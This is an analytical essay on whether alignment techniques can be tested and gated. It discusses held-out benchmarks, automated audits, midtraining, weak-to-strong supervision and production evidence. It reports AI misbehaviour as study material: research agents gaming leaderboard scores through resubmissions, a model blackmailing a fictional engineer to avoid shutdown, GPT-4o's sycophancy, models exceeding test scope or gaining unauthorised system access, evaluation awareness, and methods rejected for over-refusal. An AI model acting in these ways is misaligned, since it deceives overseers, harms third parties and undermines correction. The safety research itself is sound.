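For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark that the agents never saw, which had to test the same cause of misbehaviour in a different setting. In the deception suite, the agents worked on three parts of MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure, and the held-out test was DeceptionBench, which gives the model different incentives to deceive. Power seeking and privacy had a weaker check, an unused portion of a benchmark the agents were already working on.

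The top method on each leaderboard beat the untreated model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had done nothing, each comparison would have been a coin toss, and ten wins out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries. The effect is almost certainly real, though its size varied a good deal between failures.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether several benchmarks were necessary by giving one team of agents working on prompt injection only a single benchmark to improve. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0 per cent on a second, and it widened the gap on a third by 11.9 per cent. It still closed 69.4 per cent on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark for this failure, so a gate based only on that test would have passed a method that failed on two of the four benchmarks.

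The next check used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model audits another. The auditor, here Claude Sonnet 4.6, invents a scenario and tries to provoke the failure over one, three or five turns. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. Models treated with the chosen methods scored lower than untreated models for almost every failure and conversation length.

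A better leaderboard score did not always mean a better audit. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard. On deception, the untreated model scored 7.5, a method from the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the untreated model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. The middle methods therefore achieved most of the benefit, although four methods per failure are too few to establish how audit results vary with leaderboard score.

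The deception result also differs widely between the two measures. The best method on that leaderboard closed 82 per cent of the gap on the benchmarks, but the drop from 7.5 to 5.7 on Petri's scale is only about 28 per cent of the way to a perfect 1. The audit may be harsher because the judge scores a conversation by its worst moment. Even so, this result would pass a gate set at "half the gap" on the benchmarks and fail it on Petri. It is also unclear whether either test measures alignment.

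Chen and colleagues applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted on both the held-out benchmarks and the audits. This is encouraging, but the largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about frontier scale. For four of the ten failures, the larger model also came from a different family, for example Phi instead of Llama. Those cases are good evidence that the methods work on more than one model family, but they can't isolate the effect of size.

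### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had each written a paper on at least one of the failures and had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety (2.5 years on average). The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. The study team implemented every idea, trained the target model three times and scored the results in the same way as the agents' methods.

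The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the agents tested around 150 methods per failure, while the humans couldn't see a score and try again. They also note that researchers at the leading laboratories might have had more time, resources and incentive to do better.

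In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap and the humans closed 20 per cent. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, whereas the human figure averages all six proposals. The agents' winning method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Much of the reported difference probably comes from selecting the best methods for the agents but not for the humans.

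The comparison between people and agents matters little for a technique gate, because a method that closes half the gap equally deserves a larger test whether a person or an agent thought of it. The comparison is relevant to deciding who should look for techniques.

### Larger models and the Opus 4.8 run

In two further experiments, Chen and colleagues had agents work for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, this time addressing ten kinds of harm at once. Public benchmarks would have been too slow, so the agents optimised the Petri score directly. This created new ways to cheat, because a model that refuses everything or produces gibberish looks very safe.

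The researchers therefore rejected any version of a model that refused harmless requests more often than the original, became less coherent, showed more signs of recognising the test or got significantly worse on any of the ten harms. The refusal rule accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the 32-billion-parameter model. The best version that passed every rule had a combined score of 21.6, while the highest-scoring rejected version reached 48.0. Without the refusal rule, the agents would have reported a score more than twice as high from a less useful model.

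They then ran a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through some supervised training but had missed most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, was a slightly less capable model and could only write training data, not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best, with around 2,400 training examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after full production training, closed 72 per cent.

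Getting that close with so little data is impressive. But the agent was optimising the same audit that produced the 65 per cent, so this run lacks the independent test that Petri provided in the small-model experiments. Production training also has many aims besides fixing these ten failures. And Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a developer might well do afterwards.

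The run therefore falls between stages. The model is much larger than those in the main study and nobody planted its failures, so the run is more realistic than the hidden-objective game. But the technique did not have to work as one step in a production pipeline.

### Which checks could serve as gate criteria

Gate criteria must be in place before testing, and several of the checks in the August study were, so the agents couldn't renegotiate them after seeing a score. Each short paper was also final before training began, so an agent couldn't later change its account of what the method was or why it should work.

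The most useful candidate is improvement over the untreated model on a benchmark the inventors never saw. As the prompt-injection example shows, requiring improvement on several held-out benchmarks would be safer. The criterion also needs a minimum improvement. Chen and colleagues set no pass mark for the gap closed, and accepting any positive score would be too lenient. The deception method near the bottom of the leaderboard had a positive benchmark score, but its audit score was 8.1, worse than the untreated model's 7.5.

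The capability check is a good idea, but its threshold is loose. It covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions, with 200 to 300 questions for each. A method failed if the treated model's 95 per cent confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, the intervals are so wide that the check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. All ten reported methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, yet all ten passed. The rule also makes smaller tests easier to pass, because their intervals are wider. A gate would need either more questions or a stated limit on the acceptable loss.

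Any gate for a training technique should include the rule against extra refusals, given how much it changed the results on the larger models. Compliance with the rule also needs to be measured precisely, because the winning version of the 72-billion-parameter model met the limit by only 0.001 on a ten-point scale, well within the noise.

Two weaknesses would matter if someone used the study's own results to pass a gate. The first is that the held-out benchmark helped select the method. For the audits and the larger models, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods on each leaderboard and chose the one with the highest held-out score, so the benchmark no longer counts as a held-out evaluation of that method. They acknowledge this and treat Petri as the real test. The effect is probably small because they chose from only a few methods. The ten-out-of-ten result isn't affected, since it uses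 whichever method topped the leaderboard.

Picking the best of about 150 methods is a more serious problem. Every score includes some luck, and the highest score probably includes more than most. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The real methods differ in quality, so the true inflation is probably smaller, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it exists. Some agents tried to exploit luck by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". These resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that the researchers caught.

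Repeating the whole search doesn't solve this, because each search again reports its own winner. The remedy is to retrain the model several times with the winning recipe and score it on new questions, counting every run. Training takes 30 minutes per run, so making this a condition of the gate would add little time.

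## Tests at frontier scale

A method that fixes a 2-billion-parameter model may have no effect on the models people use at work. To find out, researchers need a test that resembles real use in three respects, and a test can resemble it in any one of these without the other two.

The model should be near the most capable ones at the time of the test. GPT-4 qualified in 2023 but would not now. The training should resemble a production pipeline, so testers should apply the technique at the stage where a developer would and then do the training that normally follows. The tasks should resemble what users ask the model to do, which increasingly means long jobs with email, code and other tools.

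A technique can fail at frontier scale in three separate ways. It may depend on some feature of small models, later training may erase its effect, or the model may pick the right answer on a questionnaire but still act badly when it has tools and a goal. Outsiders can build realistic tasks for open models, but usually only the developer can reproduce a production pipeline, and even developers often skip part of it. For example, Anthropic's run on an early Claude Opus 4.8 left out the extensive reinforcement learning that might have undone the gains.

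### Performance gap recovered

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a problem researchers expect to face later, when people will have to supervise models that outperform them at the task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) replaced the human supervisor with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The hope is that the strong model will use its existing knowledge to outperform the small model.

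Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right, the student gets 75 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well as it would have with correct labels, which may still be far from perfect.

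Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, used models up to GPT-4 and held GPT-4 back while developing their methods. With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80 per cent once they added a training term that encouraged confident predictions. Recovery was particularly poor on the data for ChatGPT's reward model, where the task is to predict which answer people prefer. So there was already some reason to expect trouble with preference data from a real product.

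### From Qwen to Claude Sonnet 4

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both tiny by 2026 standards. The task was again to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

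The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best and used it to train the next. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods.

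Luck can't explain all of the improvement, though, since some of it carried over to new tasks. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to judging solutions to maths and coding problems. They could retune the settings but not add or remove components. According to Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths and made the coding results worse.

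The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. Their best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was too small to distinguish from noise.

The 0.97 and the 0.5 points probably belong to different methods, so comparing them doesn't establish that the technique collapsed at scale. Anthropic describes the method it tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as "EM Posterior", which had scored 0.78 on the chat data. Their technical account is more specific and more likely to be right. If it is, the 0.97 method was never tested in production in this study.

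The units also differ. If the half-point was a gain over the weak teacher, it would be a PGR of 0.025 with a 20-point gap to recover, but 0.25 with a 2-point gap. A PGR of 0.25 would be slightly better than the human baseline on Qwen.

### Did the technique fail, or the implementation?

EM Posterior corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. The agents' code first asks the untrained strong model which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders, and records how strongly the model leans each way. It also estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of example, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. In a simplified version, where the teacher is right with probability *r* and has chosen answer A,

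P(A is better) = *rp* / (*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability that the strong model gave to A beforehand. Suppose the teacher is right 70 per cent of the time. If the strong model gives A only a 10 per cent chance of being better, the result is about 0.21 and the label flips to B. If the strong model has no opinion, so that *p* is 0.5, the result is 0.7 and the teacher's label stands.

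On Anthropic's production data, the strong model's leanings were too weak to usefully correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was because they asked the model only for a one-letter choice between A and B. Letting it reason first, or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the text of each answer, might have produced clearer leanings.

The method works only if the strong model already noticeably favours the better answer, which can be checked without any training. There was a warning at small scale, where the method that failed on coding also relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much worse for code than for maths. A gate plan could have required the team to measure this preference on a sample of production data and go ahead only if it would overturn a stated share of the labels.

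The plan would also need to limit how many ways of asking the team may try. "Implementation failure" is often a fair diagnosis, but if developers can make it after every bad result, no test can show that the technique itself fails.

Training Sonnet 4 on correct labels would also be a useful control. If that raised the score by only a point or so, this test could not have detected much benefit from any weak-to-strong method.

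### Documents about well-behaved AI

During pretraining, the first phase in which they learn to predict text, language models are trained on a great deal of writing about AI, much of which describes AI going wrong. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether this text affects how models behave. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and made about 1 per cent of one model's training text synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

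They then asked 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. On questions with matching documents, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time and the model with the added documents 9 per cent. On questions without matching documents, the figures were 40 and 6 per cent, so the model with the added documents had learned more than a set of answers. The difference persisted after fine-tuning and preference training. Under a prompt meant to encourage good behaviour, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time and the other model 9 per cent.

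The documents can also be added late in training. When Tice and colleagues included them only in the last 1 per cent of the base model's training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 13.2 per cent when the documents were included throughout. A developer can therefore try the technique on a base model it already has. Researchers call it alignment midtraining when the documents are added between pretraining and the training that produces a finished assistant.

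This is good evidence at the level of small-model validation. The models were too weak to use tools, so Tice and colleagues could only ask what an AI would do rather than watch it act. They also did no reinforcement learning on maths or code, which frontier developers now do extensively. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so they could not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

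### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tests the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and gave a third no extra documents. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on maths, coding and question answering.

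On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. On seven chat tests, the two copies with documents mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy without documents. The agentic tests, in which the model uses tools, included part of a suite that Schoen and colleagues (2025) built to detect covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The three copies' average scores on the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

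Stories about good AI substantially raised scores on two of the chat tests, but stories about bad AI raised both scores too, one of them by more. Without the copy trained on misbehaving AI, OpenAI could easily have credited the gains to the stories about good AI. Training on any text about AI safety may be what helped. Tice and colleagues had seen a hint of this, since after fine-tuning, their model trained on misbehaviour was less misaligned than the ordinary one.

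OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. This makes the result easier to interpret but less relevant to a developer, because Tice and colleagues propose midtraining as a complement to safety training. Safety training might strengthen the effect of the documents or make them redundant, and we can't tell which from OpenAI's test. The dose was also fairly small, at about 340 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with at least 500 million in Tice and colleagues' work. OpenAI suggests that its dose may have been too small.

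### Other recipes for midtraining

Quantity is probably not the whole explanation, however. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) got large effects from 41 million tokens. They trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave and why, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that fit the specification. They tested the models in a simulated job as a company's email agent, where the model discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these reductions.

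This fits the suspicion that OpenAI's test left out something the documents need to work. But Li and colleagues' specification dealt with self-preservation, which is what the email test measures. They also found that the newer Qwen model did about as well without any documents when it had enough fine-tuning with written reasoning, so the documents' advantage might disappear in a pipeline with heavy reasoning training.

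Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried a similar combination on Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on example conversations improved the results on all four of its safety tests, which were deliberately unlike the training data, and midtraining improved most of them. Before that, the team spent many weeks getting no benefit from midtraining and often seriously damaged the model's abilities. Some of the damaged models may have lost the ability to call tools. Such a model looks safe on any test where misbehaving requires a tool call, so the team had to work out whether a model was refusing to misbehave or was unable to.

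The team thinks it helped to start from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant, and to have a model criticise and rewrite the documents, but it did not test most of these changes separately. Trial and error is a normal way to develop a technique, but the final recipe needs a test that wasn't used to choose it. Because one laboratory had so many false starts, a single negative result from another is weak evidence against midtraining as a whole.

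### Training on situations like the test

A more direct approach is to train the model on the kind of situation in which it misbehaves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Claude Why* with Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. They measured misbehaviour with three honeypots, tests that tempt the model to do wrong, in this case by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

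Before fine-tuning, the model gave in to the test's temptations 22 per cent of the time. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

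Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots would pass almost any gate based on the honeypots alone, but it did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

One possible reason is that the model learned a narrow rule. Another is evaluation awareness, because a model trained on thousands of honeypots may have learned to recognize them. Kutasov and colleagues chose models pretrained before the blackmail scenario became public, so the models could not have read about it in pretraining, but they could still have learned to recognize tests from the new training data. When choosing audit transcripts to study, Anthropic checks whether the model mentions being tested, but says this is far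 from enough to exclude subtler kinds of awareness. Midtraining could also teach a model to recognize safety tests, since many of the documents are about AI safety.

Kutasov and colleagues had more success with training data that looked nothing like the honeypots. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on just 3 million tokens of this data lowered the honeypot rate as far as the largest set of honeypot examples had, and the resulting model had the best overall score in an automated audit. This result is much more convincing because a model can hardly learn to recognise a honeypot from conversations in which it only advises someone else.

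The result also depended on having Claude rewrite each of its draft answers to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the honeypot rate was 19 per cent, barely below the untreated model's 22. A team that skipped it would probably have concluded that training on advice doesn't work.

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether the benefits of a related technique, training on documents about those principles, survive later training. The benefits lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model, but the only tasks used were ones that teach harmlessness, which would be expected to reinforce the effect. OpenAI's midtraining test included reinforcement learning on maths and code but no safety training. A production pipeline contains both kinds of training, so each team tested its documents against only part of the training that would follow.

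### Rewarding beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues applied the technique during reinforcement learning. They replaced 5 per cent of a standard training mix at OpenAI with conversations that were used to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The comparison model was trained only on the standard mix, from the same starting point and with the same amount of computing power.

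The treated model did better on 44 of 53 tests built by other researchers, by 9.1 percentage points on average. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, where the added conversations were all about health, the treated model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

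To check whether the conversations would have helped under any reward, Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the technique's gain came from its choice of reward. This control serves the same purpose as OpenAI's copy trained on stories about misbehaving AI, and here the technique passed.

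The 16 tests built from real user data served as a check for evaluation awareness, because a model should find them harder to recognise as tests. The treated model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. Ordinary requests may have left less room for improvement, or part of the larger gain on the other tests may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested. The 3.6-point gain is the better guide to what users would notice.

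The treated model also refused more often, and its refusal rate in everyday chats rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases where neither model refused, the treated model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, so refusals don't explain the improvement. But in their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original. This model might well have failed under that rule.

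### Failed tests, uninformative tests and passes

None of these tests fully met all three conditions.

| Test | Model | Training | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, weak-to-strong | Sonnet 4, nearly a year old | Production infrastructure, but a single step | Production preference data |
| OpenAI, midtraining | Similar to o4-mini, nearly a year old | Full reasoning training, no safety training | Simulated work with tools; some real chats |
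| Google DeepMind, midtraining | Gemini 3 Flash, close to the frontier | Mainly supervised fine-tuning | Simulated work with tools; long conversations |
| Kutasov and colleagues, ethical advice | Sonnet 4, a year old | Fine-tuning of a finished model | Simulated work with tools; audits |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, beneficial traits | Below the best models of 2026, judging by its science and coding scores | Standard reinforcement learning mix | Mixed, with 16 tests from real user data |

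A missing condition limits what a result can show but doesn't make it worthless. Whether the test could have come out the other way matters more. Suppose a gate criterion requires an improvement of at least 3 points. If the measured gain is 0.5 points with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.5, the technique has failed, because the whole interval is below 3. If the interval runs from −4 to 5, the same gain is uninformative. Both results are "not statistically significant", so a gate criterion has to include the smallest improvement that counts.

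A test can also be uninformative because the treatment was never effectively applied. On Sonnet 4, EM Posterior had no usable signal from the strong model, so the trial showed only that this particular way of asking failed. It is little evidence of how the method performs with a usable signal. OpenAI's midtraining result is more informative because the documents changed the model's answers to the questions from Tice and colleagues. The model had therefore absorbed the documents, but the effect still didn't extend to the agentic tests. That is reasonable evidence that this set of documents fails at this dose without safety training.

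To pass, a model trained with the technique has to beat an otherwise identical model by the stated amount, on tests unlike the technique's training data, after the rest of the training pipeline has run. Kutasov and colleagues' honeypot training doesn't qualify because its benefit was limited to situations similar to those it covered. Their advice data improved results on unfamiliar tests, but it was used in the last training step, so the benefit wasn't tested after further training.

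The health experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues comes closest to passing. It had a matched comparison, a large gap between the training and the tests, and a realistic training mix. But its error bars reflect variation between test samples, not between training runs, so the results of another run of the same recipe could differ by more than the error bars suggest. The easiest way to strengthen the result would be to train both models again, with the criterion written down beforehand.

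## Production use and whether it can confirm a technique

Developers use alignment techniques without waiting for them to pass a frontier-scale test. Many are already used to train released models, and supporters often cite this as evidence that the techniques work. But "it is used in production" can mean that a developer trained a released model with the technique, that the model behaves better as a result, or that the technique will keep working on more capable models, and adoption shows only the first.

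Anthropic used honeypot training in producing Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations. Taking the technique's adoption as a sign of success would therefore have been too optimistic, though the training may still have helped.

Developers may adopt a technique for reasons other than evidence that it works, such as its low cost or the need to fix an embarrassing behaviour just before a launch. Once the technique is in the pipeline, few teams have a reason to check whether it makes a difference.

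To show that a technique works in released models, a developer would have to give ordinary users two models that differ only in the technique and compare the results. Showing that it will also work on more capable models requires testing those models or having a good reason to extrapolate to them. Drug companies mostly avoid this second problem because, by phase 4, they have already tested the drug on the kind of patient who will take it.

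### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

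OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial in isolation. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, which is a form of preference training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

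The update went through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | What it measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in long, informal use | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
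| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |

People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the deployment tests didn't cover it and nobody had asked the expert testers to look for it. Some of the testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model update because its metrics were good, despite a few people's unease.

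The A/B test is the most instructive of these checks because its design was close to an effectiveness trial. Real users tried the new model in ordinary conditions, and OpenAI compared the results with those of the existing one. But the test measured whether people liked the model, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on whether people liked its answers. A model that had learned to flatter would likely do well in both training and the test, so in that sense the A/B test wasn't a held-out evaluation, even though the users were new.

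OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to announce even subtle updates, and planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models early. The most important change for a gate is that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, can now block a launch even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

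Letting testers' unease block a launch would probably have stopped the April update. The people in charge now have permission to say no, which is useful, but this is not a gate criterion because OpenAI did not specify how many uneasy testers it takes to block a launch. They still have to decide case by case.

Production use exposed this failure in a few days because the behaviour was common and visible to users, and OpenAI could undo the change. Many of the failures alignment researchers worry about are rare, hidden or irreversible, and production use is a much poorer test for those.

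### Why an absence of disasters says little

No AI model has caused a catastrophe by pursuing goals of its own. It is tempting to give alignment techniques some of the credit.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses a version of this reasoning in arguing that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. One supporting claim is that severe, undetected misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier Anthropic models. Another is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.

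Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

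The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The review gives informed outsiders' judgement of the quality of an argument, and the part they doubted was the one about alignment techniques.

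When a model's capabilities are limited, a year without a disaster is weak evidence that an alignment technique worked. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that it worked. If it did, the model will not cause a disaster, and if it did not, the model is misaligned but so limited that it has only a 1 per cent chance of causing one this year. After a year without a disaster, the probability that the technique worked should rise only to about 50.3 per cent, because such a year was nearly certain either way.

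Now suppose the model is so capable that, if misaligned, it would cause a disaster within the year with 90 per cent probability. A year without disaster then raises the probability that the technique worked to about 91 per cent. This is real evidence, but someone had to accept what looked beforehand like a 45 per cent risk of disaster to get it. An absence of disasters is strong evidence for a technique only if a misaligned model would very probably have caused one, and nobody should rely on luck when deploying a model that dangerous.

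The limits on capability are also getting harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, and the tasks could not put an upper bound on its capability. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Limited capability is the best reason for thinking the risk is low, but that reason gets weaker with each generation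 of models and does not show that the alignment techniques can be trusted.

Smaller failures should be more informative than disasters because there are more of them. In a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking misuse that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. The nine runs therefore can't give a failure rate for ordinary use, but they are evidence that whatever alignment training the model had did not reliably work in that setting.

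People also have to notice the failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. The scan missed the fourth, from January 2026, because Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts that staff found in August while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

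The wider search is reassuring, but for about seven months there was "no known incident" even though the logs contained one. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as one in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. This is the opinion of one former employee, though a well-placed one. If Benton is right, the lack of such an incident is poor evidence that a technique works.

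### From the model to the deployed system

Could tests before release make up for what production use fails to show? A paper from May 2026 argues that tests of the model alone cannot. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it (its prompt, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context, including the users, the tasks and the human oversight. If S and C can vary, knowing M does not determine B.

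Their example is a system that advises doctors. One hospital passes each question straight to the model and shows the first answer. Another uses the same model but makes it ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the first system answers the question as asked, while the second withholds a recommendation until it has the missing facts. Because both systems use the same model, no test of the weights alone could distinguish them.

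Vishwarupe and colleagues also examined 16 existing benchmarks. None measured whether a system helps the user check its answers, and only one gave even partial credit for letting the user steer how the model works. They then tested three models with four kinds of scaffolding, in 180 conversations. A prompt designed to help users check answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2. The same prompt had no detectable effect on GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 throughout.

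The formula needs a small extension to apply to techniques. If M₁ is a model trained with the technique and M₀ is the same model trained without it, the technique's effect in a particular deployment is

f(M₁, S, C) − f(M₀, S, C)

A laboratory test measures this difference for one or a few choices of S and C. The result applies to real use only if the difference stays about the same when S and C change, and sometimes it does not. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, a system prompt about Python formatting brought back misalignment that their standard questions had not detected.

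The paper's title claims a little more than its argument supports, at least for techniques. Tests of a model can't establish how it will behave in every deployment, but if a technique helps under fifty varied kinds of scaffolding, it is reasonable to expect some benefit under a fifty-first. The argument is strongest against a score from a single fixed set-up, which most benchmarks still provide. Helping users check answers is also only one part of alignment, and a model with a hidden goal might do it very well.

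Developers already measure deployed systems through usage data, A/B tests and complaints, so one could object that they don't need a benchmark to learn how a system behaves in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that developers do this, but argue that the measurements track the deployer's goals, such as whether people come back and finish their tasks, and not whether users can check an answer or who has to correct mistakes. They would welcome developers standardising what they already do, provided it covers the user's interests too.

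The GPT-4o episode supports both sides. OpenAI's A/B test measured a deployed system directly, but its result was misleading for the reason Vishwarupe and colleagues give. Early usage data and feedback, also direct measurements, then revealed the problem within days. Measuring the deployed system seems necessary, and it works when someone measures the right thing.

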